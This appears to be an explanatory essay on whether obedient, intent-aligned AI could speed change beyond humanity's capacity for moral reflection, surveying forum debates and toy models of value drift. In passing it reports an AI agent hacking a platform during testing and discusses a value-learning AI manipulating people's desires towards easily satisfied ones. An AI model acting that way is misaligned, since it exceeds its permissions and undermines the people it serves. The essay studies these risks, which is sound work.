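# Does obedient AI change the world faster than human values can adapt?

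## What obedient AI is, and what it means for human values to drift

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of this research concerns systems that disobey by pursuing goals of their own, hiding what they are doing, or resisting correction. A smaller line of argument concerns AI that faithfully does what people ask. Some researchers think such AI could still damage human values, because it would speed up technology and social change more than it speeds up moral reflection (the thinking, discussion and experience by which people revise their values for reasons they can endorse). Others reply that obedient AI should come first because it can protect that reflection, that society should slow the change, that AI can help people adapt, or that values drift without AI too.

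Much of this debate took place in posts and comment threads on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. People there often coin a term in passing and others use it differently without settling on a meaning, so the terms need some care.

### Trying to do what someone wants

Obedient AI is AI that does what its user or operator intends. The nearest technical term is intent alignment. The usual definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano used the longer name, "intent alignment", in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he described systems that would do for people what people now do for each other.

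The important word is "trying", because alignment in this sense describes only motives. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who does their best for H but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. More knowledge would make this person a better assistant but not a more aligned one. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A still counts as aligned. A would also try to judge whether the choice matters enough to H to ask first, and it could get that wrong too.

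The definition covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out what that is. Christiano says explicitly that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors.

Suppose H has quarrelled with his sister and wants her out of the family firm, though a year from now he will be ashamed of this. His AI finds a clause in the shareholders' agreement that can be used to remove her, drafts the letters, and asks him whether he is sure. He says yes, and she is out by Friday. On the ordinary meaning of "want", the AI's conduct fits the formula, because it understood H correctly, tried to do what he wanted, and did it well.

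However, Christiano does not quite use "what H wants" in its ordinary sense. He concedes that the phrase is even harder to pin down than "trying", and he explained in the comments that he had in mind some hard-to-define idealization of a person's wants. On that reading, the AI should perhaps give weight to next year's shame. I doubt this removes the difficulty.

The AI would have to predict what a wiser H would want. A wrong prediction would count as a failure of knowledge, not of alignment, and H could not easily check it. So on either reading, an intent-aligned AI can help H do wrong, because H's wish was bad or because the AI wrongly predicted what a wiser H would want.

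Other researchers use "alignment" to mean the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well. An aligned AI that damages human values is close to a contradiction under that definition, but an ordinary possibility under Christiano's.

### Instructions and corrections

Instruction-following is a narrower target, in which the AI's main goal is to carry out the instructions of its principal (the person or group in charge of it) as the principal meant them. Seth Herd, who proposed this target for the first very capable AI systems, stresses that such an AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than working out what they want and delivering it. He compares it to a good employee who is certain that the boss needs a holiday but still wouldn't clear the boss's calendar without asking. The employee also avoids plans that would make later instructions impossible to follow, such as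 spending the whole budget before the boss has seen the plan.

That last habit overlaps with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, redirection or shutdown from the people in charge of it. Herd regards instruction-following as one form of corrigibility in the broad sense. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has worked on corrigibility itself as the goal to give an AI.

In the family firm example, an intent-aligned AI may start looking for the clause once it understands what H wants. An instruction-following AI waits until he tells it to look. A corrigible AI stops if he changes his mind. None of these properties makes the plan's unkindness a reason for the AI to stop.

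Developers favour these targets partly because customers pay for AI that pursues the customer's aims, and partly because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a machine. An AI that accepts correction also lets its developers fix their mistakes as they go.

### What current models obey

The models people use today are only partly obedient. They generally follow instructions but refuse some, and their developers have trained values into them.

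OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that determines which instruction a model follows when two conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest. Root rules apply to everyone in every conversation, while guidelines are defaults that are easily overridden. A hard rule applies when a user wants help making a bomb. But if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should provide one, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks for an ethical justification. The company describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they thought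 good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for a very large number of people.

The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* arranges the guidance around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, but OpenAI does not mean literal obedience by it. In an example that Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes, a model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier remark that they like predictable hours, provided it shows the assumption and lets them correct it.

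The new text also addresses the problem of the family firm fairly directly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two failures: following instructions only to the letter, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may point out that the user could regret an angry email and help them think again, but it may not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have made. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives a more everyday example. Someone has asked the model to keep them from ordering sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate dessert. The model should ask one simple question and, if they confirm, place the order.

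This is still obedience. H gets a chance to reflect, but the letters go out if he does not take it. Under the same update, models should also support human oversight, correction and shutdown, which is corrigibility.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, works from a written constitution. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's comparable document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. A model built around character and virtue relies more on what its developer taught it to care about, so "obedient" describes it less well.

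Models also don't reliably follow these documents. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and CNA contrasted the update with the company's disclosure that one of its autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Fully obedient AI remains an idealization, and the argument about human values is about what would follow if developers achieved it.

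Some existing rules concern how models affect their users. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Such a rule applies to each conversation separately, but the worry about values is mostly about the combined effect of a great many conversations, nearly all of them unobjectionable.

### Drift, corruption and lock-in

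Value drift is change over time in what people care about, whether the change is good or bad. In 1800 many European gentlemen would risk their lives in a duel over an insult, and by 1950 almost none would. Most people are now glad of this drift.

Value corruption is drift that goes wrong by some standard. One possible standard is what the person would endorse after careful reflection. For example, a reformer might win office, meet no serious opposition for ten years, and come to care mainly about staying in power. If he reflected carefully, he would be horrified by what he now wants. People disagree about which standard to use, and the disagreement matters because without a standard we can't distinguish corruption from other drift.

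Value lock-in occurs when one set of values is fixed so firmly that later people cannot revise it. A government with obedient AI in its schools, courts and police might hold a country to its founders' values permanently, because later generations would have no way to change them. Even if those values were decent, any mistakes in them would remain.

The most obvious remedy for corruption, stopping values from changing, risks lock-in because it would also prevent the good changes that moral reflection might have brought. Both can happen if values go wrong first and somebody then locks them in.

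This differs from two more familiar fears about AI. One is that the AI has bad goals. In the stereotypical case Christiano described on the AXRP podcast, humanity wants to flourish and the AI wants a great many paperclips. Intent alignment, if it worked, would solve that problem. The other fear is misuse, where the AI obeys someone who means harm, such as the would-be bomb-maker. Hard rules and refusals are meant to stop such people.

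In the case at issue here the AI has no hostile goal and the user has no malicious one. People ask for entertainment, for faster research, for a persuasive essay on something they half believe, and they get it. Any damage comes from what these things do, together and over time, to what people care about. A refusal rule needs a harmful request to refuse, and there may not be one. (Someone who uses AI on purpose to change other people's values, a propagandist for instance, belongs under misuse, although the effects on the victims could look much the same.)

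### The debate since 2018

Christiano published his definition of alignment on 7 April 2018. He kept it narrow partly because the problems it left out seemed to him much less urgent. When a forum reran the post later that year, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these forums, objected in the comments. He thought the narrow definition made some crucial problems look unimportant by moving them out of "alignment". These included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation. Christiano withdrew the remark about urgency because he thought a definition should not be used to rank research. He agreed that AI might corrupt values and that this was a real problem. He still put alignment first, for reasons he called quantitative and dependent on the facts, and he wanted the other problem to have its own name.

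Dai's December 2018 posts developed the worry that AI aligned in Christiano's sense could give people power and novelty too quickly for their moral development to keep up.

Obedience returned as an explicit proposal in May 2024, when Herd argued that instruction-following was easier to achieve than alignment with human values and more likely to be what developers would try. He acknowledged the drawback that humans would remain in charge, with all their power struggles and foolishness. Work on corrigibility continued meanwhile, and in December 2025 a forum post offered what its title called the first formal guarantees of corrigibility.

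By late 2026, AI companies were publishing policies on what a model should obey. On 3 November, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's new Spec was close in philosophy to the old one, but he regretted that the company had cut back its sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI had classed the change as style guidance, and he did not think loving humanity was a question of style.

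## The argument that obedient AI outruns moral reflection

Wei Dai set out the argument in a forum post of 16 December 2018. The post is short, and he supplied much of the detail in his replies to the people who commented on it. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values give sensible answers only in conditions fairly like those in which people acquired them.
2. Obedient AI will quickly give people powers they have never had and put them in situations nobody has met before.
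3. It will speed up the technology behind these changes more than it speeds up the understanding people need to handle them.
4. So people will have to act on their values in conditions where those values no longer work, before they have had time to revise them.
5. Therefore human values will fail or become corrupted, even though the AI obeys throughout.

Values can fail without being corrupted. They fail when they give a bad or arbitrary answer to a new question, as when a man has no idea what he owes to a software copy of himself. If he then spends three years among copies who agree with everything he says, and can no longer bear disagreement from anyone else, his values have probably become corrupted too.

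Dai expects this to happen unless designers build AI specifically to avoid it. He thinks obedient AI could push the world in a bad direction compared with having no AI, but still be much better than AI with its own goals.

In another post that month, Dai made the more general argument behind this one, that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people. Researchers often assume that the human is the safe part of the system and ask whether the AI does what the human wants. Dai thinks this assumption is unjustified. If an AI does exactly what its user wants, any fault in those wants directly affects the world.

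### The analogy with machine learning

A program trained to recognize animals in daylight photographs may mistake a badger for a skunk in a photograph taken at night, and report the same confidence as before. The change from day to night is a distributional shift, which takes a system outside the range of situations in which its responses were formed. An adversarial example is an input that someone has found or built, usually by searching, to make the program err. An attacker might alter a photograph of a badger so slightly that no person sees the difference, but the program calls it a toaster.

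Dai thinks human values have both weaknesses. He regards a person as partly a collection of learning modules that nobody designed with much foresight, and he sees no reason why these modules would avoid the problems that artificial ones have. He used to think of human misjudgements as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison with AI led him to think that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

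A careful AI can avoid the faults in people's judgement if they are rare, but if people judge well only in a narrow range of situations, almost any large change will take them outside that range.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists resistance to adversarial inputs among the problems that researchers have not fully solved. Machine learning therefore has no finished remedy that could be adapted for people, though this is not direct evidence about people themselves.

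Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, doubted that the analogy added much. He agreed that some inputs make people behave badly by standards they would endorse, but he thought the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different from those in machine learning. He seems right about the solutions, because an engineer can retrain a classifier on ten thousand doctored photographs but nobody can retrain a voter in that way.

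People have already survived one very large distributional shift. As another contributor to these forums pointed out, humans still avoid pain and injury, although the dangers are now cars and not whatever threatened our ancestors 100,000 years ago. Human values have adapted to change better than an image classifier, which can fail on a picture almost identical to one it has seen. But our ancestors had a very long time to adjust, and avoiding injury is easier to apply in a new environment than a view about who should count as a person.

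A commenter on Dai's post raised the more basic difficulty of how a person's values could be mistaken. A classifier that calls a badger a toaster is wrong because the picture shows a badger, but there is nothing comparable to check a person's values against, since for the purposes of alignment they are the standard.

Dai answered that outside familiar conditions our values probably start giving something like random answers, and that it seems wrong to treat random answers as what someone really wants. The commenter replied that he expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, and that he thought any basic value was arbitrary in the sense that nothing further justified it. Dai admitted that he had no formal account, but he thought some values were less arbitrary than others. Values that someone learned as a child about familiar situations, or that have deep philosophical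 support, seemed to him to have a better claim than a value produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He also revised his description, saying that our values apply to our mental models of the world and not to the world directly, so in a sufficiently alien situation the model breaks down and the values have nothing to apply to.

The analogy is probably weakest here, because it needs a standard for what makes a value wrong and Dai offers only an intuition about where to look for one. Most of the cases below need only a modest standard, which is that the person would regret the result if they thought about it for long enough.

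### Four ways for obedient AI to damage values

Dai's first concern is that people could get too much power or novelty too fast. A man of ordinary decency might ask his AI for a virtual town and get one with ten thousand inhabitants who may or may not feel anything. He learned to be decent among people who could complain, leave or hit back. The inhabitants can do none of these things, and nobody has worked out whether it matters how he treats them. In later notes, Dai allowed that such power over virtual worlds or space colonies might reveal what someone was like all along instead of corrupting them, though the inhabitants would be treated much the same either way.

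New circumstances can make a principle fail, as well as a habit. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, gave an example in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). Suppose people can exist as software and copy themselves. If every copy has an equal vote, one person can make millions of copies and decide every election. Shah thought that this looked bad, that our present egalitarian values probably endorsed it, and that we had not thought it through. Nothing in our experience has trained us to consider such a case. The interview appeared two days after Dai's post, but Shah did not get the idea of distributional shift from Dai. He had begun applying it to many subjects in about May of that year, though he said Dai's posts had brought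 it to mind before the interview.

AI could also invent options that some parts of a person's motivation cannot resist. Dai's examples are stronger forms of addiction to video games and social media. Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy asks an AI for a game he will really enjoy. The AI writes one, notes where he loses interest, and rewrites it overnight. By spring he has given up football and the friends he played with, and every day he sincerely asks for more of the game. OpenAI's rule for an impulsive dessert order, which is to ask one simple question before placing it, would do little for him because he would say yes.

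In his newsletter, Shah imagined an extreme case in which everyone is permanently on recreational drugs that have no side effects. He thought it unlikely that anyone would then check whether this was what people had wanted. Such an error would be unusually hard to correct, because the people who would have to correct it would be enjoying the drugs.

The third danger arises when an AI tries to find out what someone likes most. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may already succeed by fooling the part of the mind that judges how much our actions help others. Suppose a woman asks her AI to find the cause she would feel best about supporting. It tests her reactions to many charities and picks one that sends her a weekly letter from a named child but does almost nothing for the child. The AI misleads her without intending to, because it looks for whatever she approves of most strongly,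 and she strongly approves of some things she has misjudged.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she misjudges only one option in a million, but any option she misjudges looks better to her than every option she judges correctly. If she looks through a hundred options by herself, her chance of meeting one she misjudges is about one in ten thousand. If an AI looks through ten million for her, it will find about ten, and all ten will be at the top of its list. The larger search makes her far more likely to choose badly, even though her judgement is no worse.

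Finally, an AI could produce a moral argument that is extremely persuasive and wrong. Suppose a woman who pays for her disabled brother's care has begun to resent it, and asks an AI for an honest analysis of whether she has to continue. The AI argues persuasively and in good faith that nobody can owe a duty they never agreed to. She can't find the flaw, so she stops paying. A fairly well-known objection is that most of us think we must pull a drowning child out of a pond even though we never agreed to, but she doesn't think of it. A friend could have given her the same bad argument, but would probably have argued it less well, and wouldn't have been having the same conversation with a million other people.

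In all four cases the AI is trying to help. Dai treats deliberate manipulation by other people's AIs as a separate problem. He concedes that some of this would happen without AI, including new addictions and new technologies in general. But he claims that AI would by default make the problem much worse, because it would speed up such inventions more than it would speed up progress in handling them safely.

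That might be so because an AI that improves by trying things and measuring the results has far more to learn from when answers come quickly and people agree on them. A company can tell within a week whether a new game holds its players' attention. The players may need twenty years to find out whether it is good to spend most of one's youth inside the game, and they may not agree even then. This is a reason to expect a gap, but Dai's post offered no measurement of one.

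### If the AI understands the danger

The commenter who asked how values could be mistaken also objected on practical grounds that most people would rather not have their values corrupted, so an AI aligned with them should share that preference. The commenter added that if Dai could think of the danger, a much cleverer AI surely could too, and would try hard to avoid it.

Dai replied that other people might not think of the problem or might not care much about it, and that under some designs their AI would give it only as much weight as they did. Someone who thinks his values are finished will not ask his AI to protect his ability to improve them. Dai thinks this indifference is probably a mistake and would like those people's AIs to help them correct it, which a merely obedient AI has no particular reason to do.

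He was not confident about his own case either, though he cared a great deal. The AI would face many choices that it could not settle from what it knew of his values, and it might not know how to ask him without risking corrupting him. Suppose it has to decide whether software copies of its owner may inherit his house, a question he has never considered. To ask him, the AI must choose which considerations to present first and how vividly to describe them, and because the question is so new to him, those choices may settle his view. Asking freely may therefore corrupt him, even if the AI tries hard not to. But if it keeps quiet whenever it is unsure, it will either freeze or limit itself to options that seem safe and are often poor.

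Dai's dilemma is real, but its severity varies. Doctors explain unfamiliar choices to frightened patients every day, and the wording affects what the patients choose, yet few people conclude that doctors should stop asking patients to choose. Patients know roughly what pain and death are, and they can talk to others who have faced the same operation. The dilemma gets worse as those aids disappear, so it is worst in the conditions this argument's proponents predict.

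A later commenter tried to argue the problem away by claiming that if people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, there is no hope of a solution, and if they can, an AI with an accurate model of people could identify them too. This leaves out mistakes that people can identify only after twenty years. An accurate model of the woman on the evening she read the argument about her brother would include her failure to see the flaw. To see it, the AI would need a model of the woman she might become after long thought, and nobody could easily check whether that model was accurate.

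In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah preferred a different design, an AI that does what people currently want or mean and changes as they change. It would not project today's values onto a future where those values may not fit. People would adapt to the new conditions, and the AI would then learn what they valued. A great advantage of this design is that nobody has to solve moral philosophy in advance. But it relies on people to adapt, and Dai worries that they won't have time.

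### Would people notice?

Shah accepted that there was a problem, but he thought the comparison with machine learning made it look worse than it was. People can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they do and don't know, so they ought to be able to tell when a case is unlike anything they have met. He fully expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong outside present conditions, but he didn't think this was obviously true of slow, explicit reasoning. His own example about voting gives his view some support, since he saw the difficulty that would arise if people copied themselves a million times, even though nobody has yet done so.

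Dai granted that explicit reasoning might reach correct answers given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But he thought it could often be wrong in the short and even medium run, and that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever reach correct answers. He also thought explicit reasoning probably had its own adversarial examples, in the form of persuasive but false arguments.

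In his other post, Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms built into people. The commenter cousin_it thought this was backwards, because reflection can lead people almost anywhere and instinct restrains them. If someone's grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring in a golden age, but he feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong, cousin_it thought he should trust the instinct.

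Twentieth-century history gives cousin_it's view a good deal of support. Dai replied that our instincts developed from a very narrow set of cases, and he gave an example from outside it. A player discovers that a future computer game has unintentionally produced creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, and does that still help if the player never intends to resume it? What if the player can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a number, or if other copies of the game, with the same creatures, will keep running elsewhere in the galaxy forever? Does the player owe these creatures protection from suffering, or happier lives than they would otherwise have had?

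Most people have little intuition about the last few of these. Dai added that leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because if shutting it down is permissible, you may be wasting resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

One reader tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is the irreversible destruction of something unique. On this principle, it would be wrong to simply switch the game off, but acceptable to save it and stop, provided there is some chance of resuming. Dai replied with a case of two computers, each holding one creature and cut off from the other except for a button that destroys the other machine and earns a small reward. Aaronson had argued that deletion is wrong partly because of what the rest of society loses. The creature with the button has never had access to the other's knowledge and would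 lose nothing, so by that reasoning it may press. In a variant, one creature can read the other's memories while the other suffers terribly with no end in sight, and the principle forbids pressing because the memories are valuable. The reader said he had never meant the principle to cover every imaginable case. That is fair, but the dispute was about unforeseen cases, and the principle handled those no better than intuition did.

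Dai agreed with cousin_it that reflection goes wrong pretty often, but saw no remedy except learning to do it better, perhaps with AI's help. He later moved closer to the objection, suggesting that intuition and explicit reasoning should check each other and that the confusion we feel when they disagree is a warning.

This position is more attractive than trusting the gut or the theory alone, but Dai himself pointed out its limits. Gut and theory can err in the same direction, as they do whenever someone reasons towards what he already wants. One can be so confident that it overrides the other. When they disagree, the person still has to act, and it isn't clear what the safe choice would be. Dai thought the check protected people from each other much of the time, and he gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible examples of its failure. He doubted that it would hold against something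 that searched harder for ways past it.

Dai asked whether anyone had tried the same approach in machine learning, with different kinds of system checking each other. Shah had heard in conversation that an adversarial example that fools one neural network tends to fool others with different architectures, so using a panel of networks mostly doesn't help. He had also heard that some quite different methods of classifying images seem to be more robust. If this carries over to people, the check helps only to the extent that reasoning differs from intuition, and a lot of human reasoning consists of finding grounds for intuitions.

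On balance, Shah came to agree that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples, though he still held that human reasoning has worked well in environments very far from the ones it evolved in. His objection seriously weakens the idea that values would fail without anyone noticing. Anybody can see that the sentient creatures in the game pose a strange question, but answering it might take decades, and people would go on playing in the meantime.

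### How far reflection could fall behind

Moral reflection can fall behind technological change even if obedient AI speeds up both. Suppose, for illustration, that before AI, a year of reflection was just enough to deal with a year of technological change, and that obedient AI makes technology change 10 times as fast and reflection 2 times as fast. After ten years, people would have gone through as much change as once took 100 years but done only as much reflection as once took 20, which would leave them 80 years behind.

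In general, if technology runs at *a* times its old pace and reflection at *b* times, the backlog after *t* years is (*a* − *b*) × *t*. If technology then stopped, reflection would need (*a* − *b*) × *t* / *b* more years to clear it. With technology at 10 times its old pace for ten years, the results are:

| Pace of reflection | Years of reflection done | Backlog in years | Further years needed if technology stops |
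|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 times | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 times | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 times | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If AI doubles the speed of reflection, people need 50 years to deal with a century's worth of change, instead of the 100 they would have needed without AI. So AI has helped reflection in absolute terms, and the trouble comes entirely from technology speeding up more than reflection did.

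The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that reflection used to keep pace exactly with change. If it could have coped with five times as much change as it met, 20 years of reflection would be enough for the whole century's change, and there would be no backlog. Anyone who thinks social media had already outrun us would start the calculation with a backlog.

There is reason to suspect that moral reflection would not speed up much. In the podcast interview, Shah considered whether moral progress happens only because younger generations bring different views. He thought this could be a problem, though he hoped that training people to reason better might help. If progress does depend on new generations, AI can do little to speed it up, because ten years is less than half a generation no matter how much happens in them. The first row of the table would then apply.

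Some reflection also needs experience. Shah mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable method of interrogation until he had himself waterboarded. He changed his mind, though he must have already known that it was very unpleasant. Hitchens quickly learned what he had missed, but it would take much longer to learn what it is like to grow old among software copies of one's friends.

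Institutions offer a rough comparison to moral reflection, although the two are not the same. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes AI as progressing faster than human institutions adapt, and discusses aviation safety as a case where everyone had a strong interest in getting things right. Deaths per passenger-kilometre still took 50 years to fall by roughly two orders of magnitude, even though people in aviation agreed on what a crash was.

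People often don't agree on what would count as success in moral questions. Dai wrote in a later comment that we seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, before we can know the right way to reflect on values. He added that morality is in large part a status game, and that hardly anyone will admit to playing it. If so, a year of apparent moral reflection may contain only a few weeks of actual reflection, and the backlog is larger than the table shows. A society that was mostly competing for status would also have failed to deal with each year's changes before AI, so obedient AI would be outrunning moral reflection that was already far behind.

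A backlog also need not cause damage. Shah remarked in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that he expects and wants his own stated preferences to change as he learns more. Some of the values people pick up in those ten hurried years may be good ones that they later approve of on reflection. The serious cases are decisions that people cannot undo just by changing their minds. If a parliament gives software copies the vote in the sixth year, and by the thirtieth most of the original citizens think this was a mistake, they will have to persuade the copies to agree to reverse it.

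## The feedback loop when AI serves values that it helps to change

Rohin Shah preferred an AI that follows people's values as they change. However, an AI that could transform how people live would cause many of the changes in their values, and would then serve the values it had helped produce.

Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, has developed this into a separate argument. He published a long version on the forums, which drew no comments, and a shorter one on 16 February 2026, which drew eighteen. Dai worried mainly that people would face conditions their values could not handle, whereas Dearnaley worries that technology will make the values themselves easy to change, so that an AI that aims at whatever people want will keep changing its own target.

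### How AI could move its own target

Dearnaley considers AI that is much more capable than any person and that developers have built by value learning. Its goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they are, and it studies people to find out what they value. This counts as obedient AI as long as "human values" means the values of the people alive at the time.

He thinks human values come partly from genes, which nearly everyone shares, and partly from culture, which varies from place to place and changes slowly. Some cultural change is just fashion, but much of it has been a useful response to new circumstances. Feudalism, for example, can't support a technological society. The genetic part has pulled people back whenever culture went too far.

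Very capable AI could loosen both parts. It could shift culture much faster by tailoring media and conversation to each person, and Dearnaley expects this to begin as soon as such AI exists. It could also design drugs that strengthen or weaken desires. Ozempic already reduces hunger, and he imagines a pair of such drugs for every human drive. With brain interfaces, engineers might make someone a fan of a thing by acting directly on the neurons that represent it. Genetic engineering would go furthest, because children would inherit the changes and nothing would tend to reverse them.

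Suppose couples ask their AI for help in having children who will not be bored at school. The children grow up patient and rather incurious. Thirty years later, the AI asks them what they want for their own children, and they ask for a little more patience. The AI has obeyed both generations, but the way it met the first request helped produce the second.

Dearnaley compares this to mounting a weather vane on the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. The car's own motion affects the vane as well as the wind. At high speed the vane points roughly straight ahead whichever way the car is going, and the passengers could easily take this as confirmation that they are on the right road.

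He lists several ways such a system could behave. Values might be stable, either because society freezes them or because they change only when circumstances do. They might run away in one direction until they met some barrier, as when members of a sect compete to be holier than each other. They might swing back and forth. They might be chaotic like weather, with unpredictable moral fashions but a fairly steady long-term pattern. Or they might follow a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction and the values never return to anything like the original.

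Dearnaley thinks something like the random walk is rather likely, and he put the chance of ending up with unrecognizable values at roughly 50%. Both are personal judgements with no calculation behind them. He told a commenter that he was one person who had worried about the subject for a couple of years and could easily be wrong. The weather vane shows that feedback is possible, but how the whole system behaves depends on how strongly each part affects the others, which nobody has measured.

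An AI might also have a motive to change what people want. Researchers usually expect an AI to protect its own goals from change. But an AI whose goal is to satisfy whatever people want could change those wants and still have the same goal, just as someone who aims to wear the latest fashions keeps that aim while buying new clothes every year. Dearnaley points out that such an AI could have reason to push people towards wants that are simple and easy to satisfy, with direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres as the extreme case.

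Designers may be able to remove this motive. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied AI that acquires its values while already acting on some, and may therefore try to manipulate the process. He found that the problem can be fully solved for an AI that assigns probabilities to different possible utility functions (which score how good each outcome is), but conceded that such a design may be too restrictive. Removing the motive would also leave the feedback loop in place, because an AI without it would still have helped that couple.

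### How small steps add up

A majority might approve of every change, even on reflection, and still arrive at values that the people at the start would have rejected completely. Dearnaley finds it hard to say where on such a path things would have gone too far, because each step looks reasonable to those who take it. (Whether their agreement makes the whole path legitimate is a separate question.)

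A toy model shows how quickly this could happen, but only as an illustration, since nobody knows how to turn a society's values into numbers. The model represents those values as an arrow of fixed length in a space with a great many dimensions, one for each thing people can care about. The overlap between two sets of values is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 100% when the arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

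Suppose each step keeps 98% overlap with the values just before it, and people accept any change that small. If **v** is the old arrow and **u** is an arrow of the same length that points in a random direction at right angles to **v**, the new arrow is

**v′** = 0.98**v** + 0.199**u**

The figure 0.199 keeps the length the same. Since **u** is as likely to point towards the original values as away from them, on average it doesn't change the overlap with them. Each step therefore multiplies the expected overlap by 0.98, so after *n* steps the expected overlap is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 82% after 10 steps, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100.

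The number of dimensions also matters, because with only two, the arrow would often swing back to where it began, and the average would not show this. With thousands, almost every path stays close to the average, so the arrow is very unlikely to return by chance.

The model contains no dates, so the speed of change matters only because it determines how many steps happen in a given time. A society that takes one step a decade falls to 36% after five centuries. If AI lets it take ten steps a decade, it reaches 36% in 50 years, and somebody who was 25 at the start could live to see it.

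A pull back towards the start changes the result a good deal. Suppose that after each step something restores a fixed share of the overlap that people have lost so far:

| Share restored after each step | Overlap after 50 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 13% | 0% |
| 1% | 48% | 37% | 34% |
| 5% | 73% | 72% | 72% |

Even a weak pull stops the values from drifting indefinitely. But a natural pull, such as the one Dearnaley attributes to our genes, would probably act at a fixed rate per decade, however many steps society takes in that time. If it restores 5% each decade and society takes one step a decade, the overlap settles at 72%. If society takes ten steps a decade with the same pull, the overlap settles at about 22%. Faster change can therefore overwhelm a pull that used to be adequate, even before anyone edits human genes.

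The assumption that values move in random directions is important, because eight steps of the same size in a single direction would reduce the overlap to about zero. Moral progress might look like that, since it tends to continue in one direction. The model measures only how far values have moved, so a low overlap doesn't mean that anyone should regret the change. A Roman slave-owner, for example, would find little overlap between our values and his, partly because we reject slavery.

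### Would an aligned AI prevent this?

As with Dai's argument, some readers thought a sufficiently capable AI would deal with the problem itself. One commenter said that such an AI would know that people do not understand in detail what they want, especially in strange situations. The commenter thought an aligned AI would have to take this into account rather than simply accept whatever people currently said they wanted.

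Dearnaley replied that he had never assumed the AI would take people at their word. He imagined a large and sophisticated research project to discover what they wanted. But the research would have to keep up as what people wanted changed, or the AI would resemble a company still making the products people liked 50 years ago. Better research into current values would therefore make the AI follow each change more closely, and perhaps speed up the feedback loop.

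Another commenter thought Dearnaley had failed to distinguish changes in terminal values from changes in instrumental values. People value some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others because they expect them to lead to something else (instrumental values). Suppose a man wants all people to flourish but believes that one race is subhuman. If he meets some of its members and realizes his mistake, he will start to care about them, but his terminal value will not have changed. The commenter thought this sort of change was good, while changes in terminal values were almost certainly bad. New facts cannot give a rational agent a reason to change its terminal values, because facts about the world do not determine what anyone ought to want.

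On this view, an aligned AI should lock in terminal values immediately and leave instrumental ones free to change, and the commenter expected the AI to work this out for itself. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, set up a system to stop people building more superintelligent AI, and turn itself off, which would be better than letting the future decay into a random jumble.

Dearnaley doubted that anyone could sort human values so neatly. Evolution has made people want to satisfy hunger and thirst for their own sake, although the function of these drives is to keep us alive. People who pay for Ozempic are choosing to weaken their hunger. Many Christians want to become better Christians, so they want to change what they want. The commenter thought the drug was just a means to an end, and that values could in principle be sorted by asking someone why they want a thing until they have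 no further reason.

This test works well for a carefully reasoned plan, but less well when someone says he loves his town and can't tell you whether he loves it for itself or for the people he grew up with there. An AI that locked in the wrong answer would make the mistake permanent. Dearnaley's objection is strong against immediate lock-in, but it doesn't show that terminal values will drift.

A third reader asked what would make values wander. If values change only because people discover inconsistencies in them, change should stop when the inconsistencies run out, and society would then lock in whatever peculiarities remained. Dearnaley answered that values often change as arbitrarily as skirt lengths. If society decided today that everyone should love blue cheese, the fashion would fade, but with genetic engineering people could acquire the taste and pass it on to their children. The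 same could happen to their attitudes to animals or strangers.

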